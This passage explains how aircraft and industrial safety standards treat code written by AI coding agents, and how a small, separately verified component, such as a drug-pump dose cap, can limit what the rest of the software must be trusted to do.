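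Safety standards already require more than test results. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires engineers to trace code back to requirements and, for the most critical software, to have someone other than the author verify much of the work. It doesn't require them to prove a failure rate by testing. The standard dates from 2011, before coding agents existed, but it does require a team to qualify a tool before relying on its unchecked output. To do that, the team must produce evidence about how the tool's makers developed and tested it. Such evidence would be very hard to produce for a language model, so in practice the team has to verify AI-written code as thoroughly as a person's.

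Under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, existing software can qualify by having run long enough without failing. Code that agents rewrite every few weeks can't qualify this way, because no version runs long enough.

Engineers can also reduce how much software people have to trust. A small, separate part of the pump can cap the rate at which it delivers a drug, whatever the rest of the software requests. Agents could then write the software for screens, records and scheduling to ordinary business standards, as long as no fault in that code could override the cap. The part that needs a proof and close human attention might be only a few hundred lines long. Someone with medical knowledge would still have to choose the cap, which for many drugs is far lower for a premature baby than for an adult.
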